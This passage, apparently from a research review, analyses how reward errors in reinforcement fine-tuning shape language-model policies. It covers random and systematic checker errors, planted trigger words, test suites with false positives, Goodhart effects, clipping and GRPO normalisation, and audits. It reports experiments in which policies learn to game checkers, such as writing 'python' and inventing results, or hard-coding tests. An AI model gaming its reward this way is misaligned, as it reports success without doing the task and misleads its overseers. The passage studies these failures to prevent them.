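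### Exploits under random noise

Randomly flipping the checker's verdicts doesn't favour exploits in general. If each verdict flips with probability f, a pass rate of r becomes f + (1 − 2f)r. Suppose an exploit passes 40% of the time and an honest approach passes 30%. With 40% flips, their average rewards become 0.48 and 0.46, so the exploit's lead falls from 0.10 to 0.02. If the honest approach had been ahead, its lead would have shrunk by the same factor. An exploit that the checker accepts exactly as often as an honest solution still has the same average reward and variance as that solution.

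Like sampling noise, random flips therefore weaken whatever preference the proxy already has, whether for the exploit or for the honest solution.

Unequal noise on graded scores doesn't consistently favour exploits either. A trick that a judge always scores highly has a less noisy reward than one that works only sometimes. An ε-greedy learner would favour the reliable trick over an honest solution with the same average reward but more noise, while a softmax policy would slightly favour the honest solution.

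Random noise can favour a shortcut when it affects only one part of the reward. In the earlier format example, the format logit initially moved 8.6 times as fast as the correctness logit. If 40% of the correctness verdicts were flipped while the format check stayed reliable, the correctness signal would shrink to a fifth and the ratio would rise to 43. Plesner and colleagues had this kind of imbalance in their setup, because they never altered the penalty for failing to produce a code block. Even at a flip rate of 50%, where the test results gave no useful direction on average, the policy could still learn to format its answers.

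## Reward errors that repeat: false positives a policy can learn to trigger

Random flips weaken the proxy's preferences because the policy cannot cause them. Many real checkers instead make errors that repeat. A judge that accepts "Thought process:" as an answer once will probably accept it again, so a policy can keep earning the reward by writing that phrase. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random noise from systematic errors. Among correct answers, and separately among wrong ones, random noise is equally likely for every problem and output, so the checker's error rates stay constant throughout training. A systematic error depends on the output, so its rate can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid it.

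### Why more samples don't help

As the two-output example showed, a reward error that is the same every time changes the expected gradient, while fresh noise with mean zero adds only variance. When a reward contains both, a larger batch averages out the noise but not the fixed error, so the gradient estimate reflects that error more precisely.

If a coin flip raises or lowers each reward by 0.5 in the version where the worthless answer B earns 1.5 and the honest answer A earns 1, a single sample with a baseline of 1.25 gives a gradient estimate of either −0.375 or +0.125, where positive means towards A. Half of single-sample updates therefore move the policy towards the honest answer. With a batch of 16, only about 1% of updates do, and with a batch of 64, about one in 80,000. This is because larger batches measure the proxy reward more accurately, and that reward is higher for B.

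### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding errors to an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO for 500 updates. Each update used 64 new problems, with four outputs per problem. The table gives accuracy on 500 further problems. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

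| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common equation marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

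Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, but with half its correct answers rejected, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped. The models could still learn even when the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo filled its replies with repeated English words, which the language detector failed to classify as English. Both then improved at the arithmetic.

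Systematic false positives did damage that longer training would not have fixed. A checker that tolerated approximate answers was accepting nearly every output by about update 50. The spread in rewards had disappeared, so learning stalled.

The threshold for random flips doesn't predict any of this. The planted errors never reject a correct answer, so the true-positive rate stays at 1 and can't fall below the false-positive rate. If the errors were random, learning would slow down but keep its direction, whereas with "python" as the trigger, learning reversed.

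### Why "python" did more harm than "Certainly"

Each model learned the whole style of answer that tends to contain its trigger word, rather than just inserting the word into its usual reply. Replies that began with "Certainly!" still worked through the sum, mostly correctly. Replies with "python" contained code instead of the arithmetic, followed by a result the model made up because it could not run the code.

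Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with the conditional advantage. They scored a sample of outputs with the perfect checker, computed each output's advantage, and averaged the advantages of the outputs that contained the trigger. A positive value means these outputs score above average. The researchers then trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. Four of them show the pattern.

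| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The first and third phrases were almost equally common at the start, so the checker's initial error rates were similar, but one run plateaued and the other collapsed. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions without answering. "Let me verify" was just as bad a sign but rarer, and the model learned the arithmetic without it. This fits the earlier result that the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours grows faster. Once nearly every answer is correct, little gradient remains to make a rare phrase more common.

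Lowering a checker's error rate can even make the trained model worse. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the rule that accepted approximate answers, so that it accepted errors only above the correct answer or only below it. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. A one-sided range probably teaches a model to overestimate or underestimate, while a two-sided range still centres on the right answer.

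Making the trigger unreliable weakened it. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. This should be attributed to the trigger's lower average reward, not to the randomness itself. At 50%, the trigger earns 0.5 on average, while honest arithmetic earns about 0.2 at the start and eventually about 0.9. Honest answers must therefore have improved quickly enough to overtake the trigger.

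Chance played little part in these outcomes. Runs with three random seeds showed the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse, as did a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Chance can matter more when the policy has to discover the error itself. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger did not harm it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy trained against a language-model judge collapsed in five of ten seeds, mostly to empty replies that the judge accepted.

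### False positives in a real test suite

Planted triggers are designed to be easy to learn. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, instead examined errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of programming problems. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them all. A later project, MBPP+, provides about 105 tests per problem.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 problems for 400 updates, using the original tests as the reward in one set of runs and the additional tests in the other. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, including a rule that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points on new problems would be acceptable.

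The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward, but almost none of the difference appeared on new problems. When scored by the additional tests, the models trained on them were only 0.20 points ahead, with an upper 95% confidence bound of 0.75. The share of false positives among rewarded programs barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. In longer runs of 800 updates with two other small models, the share again showed no growth, though for one model the test for growth could easily have missed a modest rise.

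Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests and found that 47.6% were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the additional tests or unusual conventions. In 11.9% of groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to false positives.

These false positives most likely didn't spread because they had nothing in common. "Python" worked on every arithmetic problem, so each success made the trick more likely on all of them. A wrong program that passes the tests for an MBPP problem is usually a real attempt at a solution, with a bug specific to that problem. In the largest cluster of such errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and training didn't add new ones. Sampling 16 programs per problem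 before training predicted where the false positives would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two studies in much the same way, arguing in their survey that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. But Zhang's result comes only from models of about a billion parameters, and a larger model might find a general trick for passing the same tests, such as the hard-coding that Deng and colleagues observed.

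### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition for this kind of failure without any gradient noise. Their policy follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, and the checker never rejects a correct answer. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts an output and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which they call hacks. The probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q). While p rises, correctness falls whenever

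p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as hacks make up a larger share of accepted outputs, and the right side is the correctness gained as acceptance rises. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the hacked share of accepted outputs rises from 20% to 40%, correctness falls from 40% to 36% even though the reward has improved.

The hacked share itself grows when

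(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|² > 0.

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected outputs, respectively. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because common hacks contribute more to the gradient. The first term can have either sign, and it is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers.

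The simplest case is a policy with one logit for each of the three kinds of output. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so hacks' share of accepted outputs grows only if it is already above half. This is the leader's advantage from the section on chance, with a hack as one of the two equally rewarded behaviours. If 20% of outputs are correct, 30% are hacks and 50% fail, the exact gradient still raises correctness, because it moves probability from failures to both accepted kinds. If 30% are correct, 60% are hacks and 10% fail, failures have little probability left to give up, and correctness falls.

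In a language model, the three kinds of output share parameters, so the first term can be positive and hacks can grow from a small fraction of outputs. Moya and colleagues gave Qwen2-0.5B a task of replacing digits according to rules, with a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits correct but at least one other digit wrong. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test problems, but only 2.2% were correct.

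### What audits add

Nobody can detect such a failure from the training record alone, because its prompts, outputs and verdicts would be identical if every accepted answer were correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no method that relies only on this record can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking correct answers. The proof covers regularisation, and in one of their small experiments hacks became more likely despite a gradient penalty. Ackermann and colleagues' success with such a penalty doesn't contradict the proof, because their argument also assumes that the true reward changes gradually between similar outputs.

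An audit supplies the missing information by establishing whether an accepted output is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct each update.

1. Find the direction that most quickly raises the probability of the audited hacks.
2. Remove the part of it that lies along the reward gradient.
3. Add a step in the opposite direction to the ordinary update.

Because of the second step, the correction doesn't change the acceptance rate to first order. Accepted outputs are either correct or hacks, so any probability the correction removes from hacks goes to correct answers. In the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% with audits of every accepted answer and 95.2% with audits of a quarter of them.

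The formal guarantee holds only if the audits cover every hack the policy produces and the correction outweighs the incentive from the faulty reward. The digit task was also an unusually favourable test, with a tiny model and a single known hack.

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, using the perfect checker for some updates and the faulty one for the rest. When one update in ten used the perfect checker, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect checker on every second update. In most cases, the models kept writing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker therefore accepted every answer, and only the perfect one still gave a useful training signal.

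### How selection favours overestimates

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers fit a reward model to a limited number of noisy human choices between pairs of replies. Annotators' random mistakes become systematic errors in the reward, because the fitted model is a fixed function of the text and gives the same wrong score whenever the policy produces the same reply.

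The variance of this error matters because training selects for high scores. Suppose the true quality of replies and the reward model's errors are independent and Gaussian, with variances T and V. The best-scoring of N replies then scores, on average, √(T + V) × m_N above the mean, where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. A fraction V/(T + V) of that expected lead is error. *Decision System Engineering* gives an equivalent formula and notes that V is the variance of the whole error, not only of the part that changes from one scoring to the next. With T = 1 and N = 100, where m_N is about 2.51, the formulas give these results:

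| Error variance | Lead in score | Lead in true quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

Economists call this the winner's curse. It also affects systems that test changes to themselves and keep those that seem to help. In an example from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a change makes results worse by one unit, and the measurement has random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The system accepts such a change about 16% of the time, and when it does, it overestimates the effect by 1.53 units on average.

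Random noise in the reward can distort a single selection as easily as a fixed error can. Over repeated updates, the noise averages out because it is redrawn each time a reply is scored, but a reply that the reward model overrates gets the same excess reward every time.

Under the KL-penalised objective, as with reference resets, the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(R/β), where β is the penalty strength and R includes any fixed error. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if two outputs start out equally likely, their final ratio depends only on the proxy. With β = 0.2, overestimating one of two equally good and initially equally likely replies by 1 makes it e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other. In the Gaussian case, the policy's average true quality rises by T/β and its average overestimate by V/β, where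 T and V are the variances of true quality and of the persistent error.

True quality still rises in this case, so the error wastes optimisation without reversing it. The outcome can be much worse if the error's variance depends on quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a counterexample in which true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error has variance 4 for middling replies, those with quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. It averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model is unbiased. Yet about 99.8% of the replies that score above 4 are middling ones with a large positive error. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected replies never exceeds 1, whereas with an independent Gaussian error it would rise without limit. The paper gives the limit of this average as zero, but it is 1, because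 the best middling replies need the least error to reach a high score.

Exploits may often have this advantage, because they tend to be unusual outputs that are rare in the reward model's training data. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that ordinary reward models can overrate unfamiliar replies, and that policies trained on them did much better with a KL penalty than without one. Fine-tuning the reward model to be pessimistic made the penalty unnecessary. Accuracy on familiar data offers little protection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a model that fits past data almost perfectly but still recommends a choice whose real value is zero, because optimisation moves to the region where the model is wrong.

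### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues show that whether a KL penalty limits the damage depends on how quickly the probability of extreme errors falls. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, so enormous values are rare but not negligible. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. When the heavy tail comes from error, such a policy may be no better than the original. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

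Their proof moves a small share of the policy's outputs, c/t, to rewards above a threshold t, which adds at least about c to the average reward, however high t is. The table uses c = 10 and compares a power-law tail, where the probability of exceeding t is t⁻³, with an exponential tail, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above it | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail | Order-2 Rényi, power-law tail |
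|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

With the power-law tail, the policy gains the same reward for an ever smaller penalty while behaving normally in all but a tiny fraction of outputs, whereas the penalty stays near 10 with the exponential tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound.

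The last column shows the remedy that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Rényi divergence penalises large increases in an output's probability much more than KL does, so a policy can no longer make a very rare output common for only a small penalty. They prove that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting this divergence also limits how far the reward can rise. In their GRPO experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, they made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10. With higher-order Rényi penalties, the proxy stayed more closely aligned with a stronger reward model than it did with the KL penalty.

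Kwa and colleagues had to create the heavy tails because common reward models don't seem to have them. When they scored 16,000 ordinary chatbot replies with Starling 7B-alpha, the rewards looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of more than 13. A stronger search might find more exploitable sequences, but this is fair evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical problem for that model.

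Optimisation can fail even when errors are light-tailed, as in the middling-quality counterexample above, which uses only Gaussian errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the kind of dependence in that example explains why policies over-optimise reward models that look light-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines whether optimising a proxy is useless or harmful. But *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a case where large errors come with low true value and a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster.

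Pass/fail rewards can't have heavy tails because they never exceed 1. This bound rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but the policy could still exploit the "python" trigger because it could get a reward of 1 every time.

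## How clipping and normalisation turn noise into a direction

A reward error that repeats changes the average update directly. Errors that average to zero can also change it if the algorithm applies a non-linear step to each estimate. For example, if a fair bet pays +2 or −2 and a rule caps winnings at 1, the average payout falls from 0 to −0.5. PPO and GRPO apply such a step when they clip their updates, and GRPO applies another when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

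### The clipped update

PPO and GRPO usually sample a large batch from a frozen copy of the policy, split it into parts and take a gradient step on each part. By the later steps, the policy no longer matches the frozen copy. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio r of its current probability to its probability under the frozen copy. It then maximises the smaller of

r · A and clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A,

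where A is the advantage and the clip replaces any r outside the range with the nearest limit. If A is positive and r is already above 1.2, raising the token's probability no longer improves the objective, so the token contributes no gradient. The same happens if A is negative and r is below 0.8.

With an upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio r, a token with a probability of 0.8 can gain 0.16, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. To reach the limit, the first token's logit has to rise by 1.79 and the second's by only 0.18. A token that starts above 0.83 can never reach the limit. A large step can overshoot the limits, and updates on other tokens also change a token's probability. With a single gradient step per batch, as in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments and the batch-size sweep by Li and colleagues, r is always 1 and the clip has no effect.

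A small example shows how clipping gives noise a direction. Suppose a policy samples a common token 80% of the time and a rare one 20% of the time, and a coin flip sets each advantage to +1 or −1. An earlier step on the same batch has moved the rare token's logit up or down by 0.3, with equal probability. New coin flips set the advantages in the next part of the batch.

| Earlier move | Rare token's probability | Ratio | Updates that the clip removes | Average push on the rare token's logit |
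|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up by 0.3 | 25.2% | 1.26 | Those that would raise it | −0.094 |
| Down by 0.3 | 15.6% | 0.78 | Those that would lower it | +0.066 |

The common token's ratio stays within the limits in both cases, so its updates still cancel. For the rare token, each limit pulls the policy back towards the frozen copy, but the upper limit pulls harder. The average push is −0.014 times the learning rate, so the rare token becomes rarer even though the rewards contain no information. When the two tokens are equally likely, the two cases are symmetric, so clipping favours neither token.

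In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) derive the general rule that, with random rewards, a token's average contribution is zero between the clipping limits, negative above the upper limit and positive below the lower one. They argue that this favours tokens the model already prefers, because common tokens rarely reach the upper limit.

### Training on coin flips

The 21.4-point gain on MATH-500 mentioned earlier came from an experiment in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each reply a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Rewarding only replies that matched a known wrong answer raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and rewarding any reply with a boxed answer raised it by 13.8.

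Training on random rewards seems to have strengthened the model's habit of writing Python code in its replies, although it could not run the code. The share of replies with code rose from 65% to 95.6%. Before training, the model solved 60.9% of problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. If those two accuracies had stayed the same, the shift toward code would have accounted for roughly half of the observed gain, raising overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 59%.

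Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping was responsible by removing it in three ways. They switched it off in the code, enlarged the part of the batch used for each step, or sampled fewer replies per round. The last two left only one gradient step per round. No version without clipping improved reliably over 650 steps, while runs with clipping improved consistently.

However, the two controls with one step per round also made an eighth as many updates, so the models had less opportunity to change. Disabling the clip itself avoids this problem, but results varied widely across those runs, and some seeds reached high accuracy. Shao and colleagues called the clipping explanation a conjecture in the original paper, but they present it as the explanation in the abstract of the February 2026 revision.

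Much of the accuracy gain was also available without training, so the score before training understated what the model could do. Making the untrained model start its reply with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, and a prompt of meaningless Latin placeholder text raised it to 68.8%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports 50.6% with the model's standard prompt template and 69.0% with no template.

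The model may also have memorised parts of the benchmark. In one test that Gupta and Joshi review, it reproduced the rest of a MATH-500 problem from the first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the random-reward gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found little benefit, or even harm, for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The gains that Shao and colleagues found from random and incorrect rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which contains questions written after the models' training data was collected.

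### The two limits change entropy in opposite directions

Entropy measures the effect of clipping more directly than accuracy does, since it is high when a policy spreads its probability over many tokens and low when the policy concentrates it on a few. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, as in the example above.

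Clipping turns noise into a direction mainly when one token has most of the probability, which is common in language models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most likely token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. In a randomly initialised model, whose outputs are close to uniform, clipping under random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

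With random rewards and the usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect, and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. Park and colleagues also tested clipping with real rewards. They made four copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after its first update, then applied the same second update to each with neither limit, only the upper limit, only the lower limit, or both. Adding only the upper limit lowered entropy by 0.0016, while adding only the lower limit raised it by 0.0005. Because the copies shared the same data and optimiser state, this is strong evidence that clipping caused the differences.

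Longer runs with real rewards suggest that the effect matters in ordinary training. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks and three runs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Clipping | Average accuracy per attempt | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No upper limit | 38.2% | 58.5% |
| No lower limit | 35.6% | 50.2% |

Removing the upper limit helped the model find more solutions without lowering its average accuracy. The loss from removing the lower limit is less certain, because those runs varied more.

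### The dispute over clipping and accuracy

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) agree that clipping lowers entropy but deny that it explains the accuracy gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, using the same dataset, group size and learning rate as Shao and colleagues. Many runs improved without clipping, and some runs with clipping got worse. When they tightened the clipping limit, some runs failed, and the successful ones reached about 70% accuracy however tight the limit was.

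Entropy didn't predict accuracy either. It fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases. Without clipping, entropy rises because of a second-order effect of noise, which Park and colleagues leave out of their first-order analysis. Chen and colleagues calculate that, for a policy with two actions, random updates raise entropy on average when one action has a probability above about 82% and lower it otherwise.

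They argue on theoretical grounds that clipping acts too rarely to matter. It affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and they estimate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clip's correction. This comparison is not decisive, because with random rewards the unclipped part averages to zero, while the correction can keep the same direction. Averaging over the 128 replies in an update makes the noise about 11 times smaller but does not shrink a consistent bias. However, corrections to different tokens may partly cancel, so the total bias could be much smaller than their estimate of its maximum size.

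The results for other models are stronger evidence against the original account. With clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, gained about as much from random rewards as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. QwQ-32B also improved early in training on competition problems. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on those harder problems, its accuracy fluctuated without a clear trend.

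Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage to them. If n of 16 replies are correct, they calculate an expected loss of n(16 − n)/16 in the total advantage of the correct replies. The loss is 4 when half the replies are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but it is also 1.75 when only two are correct, so the formula does not separate strong models from weak ones. Coin-flip rewards provide no learning signal on average, so the loss equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have provided. A smaller loss therefore does not explain why a strong model improves with random rewards.

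Both groups find that random rewards can raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score and that clipping concentrates its outputs, but they disagree about whether this concentration causes the gain. Their results conflict most directly for runs without clipping, which showed no improvement on average in one study but often improved in the other. These runs behave much like random walks, so a few seeds could produce either result.

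Chen and colleagues also point to a difference in prompts. They say Shao and colleagues did not ask for a boxed answer, but Shao and colleagues list that instruction in their default prompt. Oertell and colleagues found no consistent improvement from random rewards, but they used a fifth of the learning rate and limited replies to 1,024 tokens.

The effect of clipping on entropy is well supported, but its effect on accuracy remains uncertain. The starting model and the prompt seem to matter more. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens, and the outcome depended sharply on whether the prompts also included a mathematics instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control, to check whether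 a training method does more than strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO's other non-linear step, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, changes how much each prompt counts. If one output in a group of eight passes, that output gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. In an evenly split group, the advantages are +1 and −1. Without the division, they would be +0.875 and −0.125 in the first group and +0.5 and −0.5 in the second. The division therefore multiplies the updates by about 3 when one output differs from the rest and by 2 when the group is evenly split.

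Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because it gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves. *What Broke & Why* (2026) exaggerates the effect when it describes GRPO as nearly whispering about evenly contested prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap, but the contested prompt still has more influence, since the absolute advantages add up to 8 in the evenly split group and only 5.3 in the group with one success.

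The table shows the average update for a prompt with one logit and groups of eight. Pass rates of 90% and 99% give the same figures as 10% and 1%.

| Pass rate | Without division | With division | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.219 | 0.464 | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 0.079 | 0.209 | 2.7 times |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.026 | 3.0 times |

A prompt with a 1% pass rate gains about 40% in weight relative to one with a 50% pass rate. With very large groups, its relative weight would increase fivefold. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that, in that limit, the policy maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average pass rate p. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% then increases the objective about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

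Dividing by the standard deviation does not by itself give purely random rewards a direction, because the advantages in each group still add up to zero. But it can make noise much larger. Suppose a judge gives eight equally good replies scores that differ only by random errors of about 0.01. These errors would produce tiny updates without the division, but with it the advantages are as large as if the replies had differed greatly in quality. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable for this reason.

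The extra weight on hard prompts could help an exploit. If a policy can't solve a problem but one reply in eight passes through a trick, that reply receives the full +2.65. The division gives this group about half again as much influence as an evenly split group in which honest solutions compete with failures. In Zhang's programming experiment, there were groups in which only wrong programs passed. However, the division favours any rare success, so a rare honest solution to a hard problem receives the same boost.

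Liu and colleagues' variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division, so a question's difficulty no longer changes its weight in this way. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that the average update then follows the gradient of the pass rate, apart from a small shrinkage from using the group mean as the baseline. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each reply's update by its length. Dividing by length makes the penalty per token ten times smaller for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens than for one of 100, which favours long wrong answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the two changes stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer and maintained reasoning performance.

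### Common habits and rare exploits

The random-reward experiments show which habits grow without useful feedback, not how often policies learn to hack a reward, because no behaviour can increase a random reward. Writing code happened to help Qwen2.5-Math-7B. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its replies, but it solved 21% of problems when it used code and 40% when it used ordinary language. A bias towards common behaviour would preserve this habit. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correctly formatted replies only if they contained no code, the model's accuracy rose by 8.9 points, whereas the format reward alone had lowered it.

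Clipping could entrench an exploit in the same way if most of the model's replies already used it. If the exploit were rare but reliably earned reward, the upper limit would instead slow its growth without stopping it. Suppose a single token decided whether the model used the exploit, and its probability could grow by at most 20% per round. From the 0.09% starting rate in the programming experiment with a loophole, the exploit would need about 35 rounds to reach half of all answers.

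## Which variance-reduction methods change the solution reached

Reducing gradient noise seems a sensible precaution, because clipping can turn noise into a consistent bias and unlucky early samples can leave a policy stuck for a long time. Some variance-reduction methods only reduce the scatter of the gradient estimates, while others also shift the average update or correct the reward itself.

In the table below, a critic is a network, such as PPO's, that predicts how much reward a partly written reply will earn. A reward-model ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Advantage-sign weighting gives an output less weight if a small change to the reward model would reverse the sign of the output's advantage. Reward dithering adds random noise to the reward.

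| Method | What it changes | Chance lock-in | False positives that repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Gradient variance only | Rarer or slower | No protection |
| Larger groups, without division by the standard deviation | Gradient variance only | Rarer or slower | No protection |
| Leave-one-out baseline | Gradient variance only | Rarer than with a low fixed baseline | No protection |
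| Critic used only as a baseline | Gradient variance only | More likely if its estimates are too low | No protection |
| Critic that also replaces part of the reward | Variance and the expected update | More likely if its estimates are too low | Could strengthen or weaken them |
| Reward-model ensemble | The reward's own error | Little effect | Reduces errors that the models don't share |
| Advantage-sign weighting | The effect of the reward's own error | Little effect | Weakens those that depend on fragile scores |
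| Audit corrections | The effect of the reward's own error | Little effect | Weakens those that the audits find |
| Reward dithering | Adds gradient variance | Could make it more likely | No protection |

### Larger batches, larger groups and leave-one-out baselines

In the two-output example, where A earns 1 and B earns 0, a low baseline of −0.5 makes half of all single-sample updates favour B. With a batch of 16, only about 1% of the first updates favour B. Larger batches therefore make an early run of updates towards B less likely, although Mei and colleagues proved that no fixed batch size guarantees that an algorithm that commits too quickly will reach the best action. When the reward is consistently wrong, averaging over a larger batch makes updates point more reliably towards the exploit.

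A leave-one-out baseline, the average reward of the other outputs in the group, is nearly equivalent to the group mean. It rises as the policy improves, so updates are less committal than with a low fixed baseline. But it is computed from the same proxy rewards, so it does not correct their errors. If a checker wrongly accepts one output in a group of eight and rejects the rest, that output gets an advantage of +1 and the others get −0.14, just as if it had been correct. The minimum-variance baseline can lead to a worse arm, so the lowest variance does not always protect best against lock-in.

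In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much these methods improve accuracy. They trained three models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The simplest version sampled one output for each of 32 problems and used the raw reward of 0 or 1 without a baseline. This update can only make accepted outputs more likely, yet accuracy on new GSM8K problems rose by 44 to 60 percentage points. On MATH, the gains ranged from 0 to 18 points.

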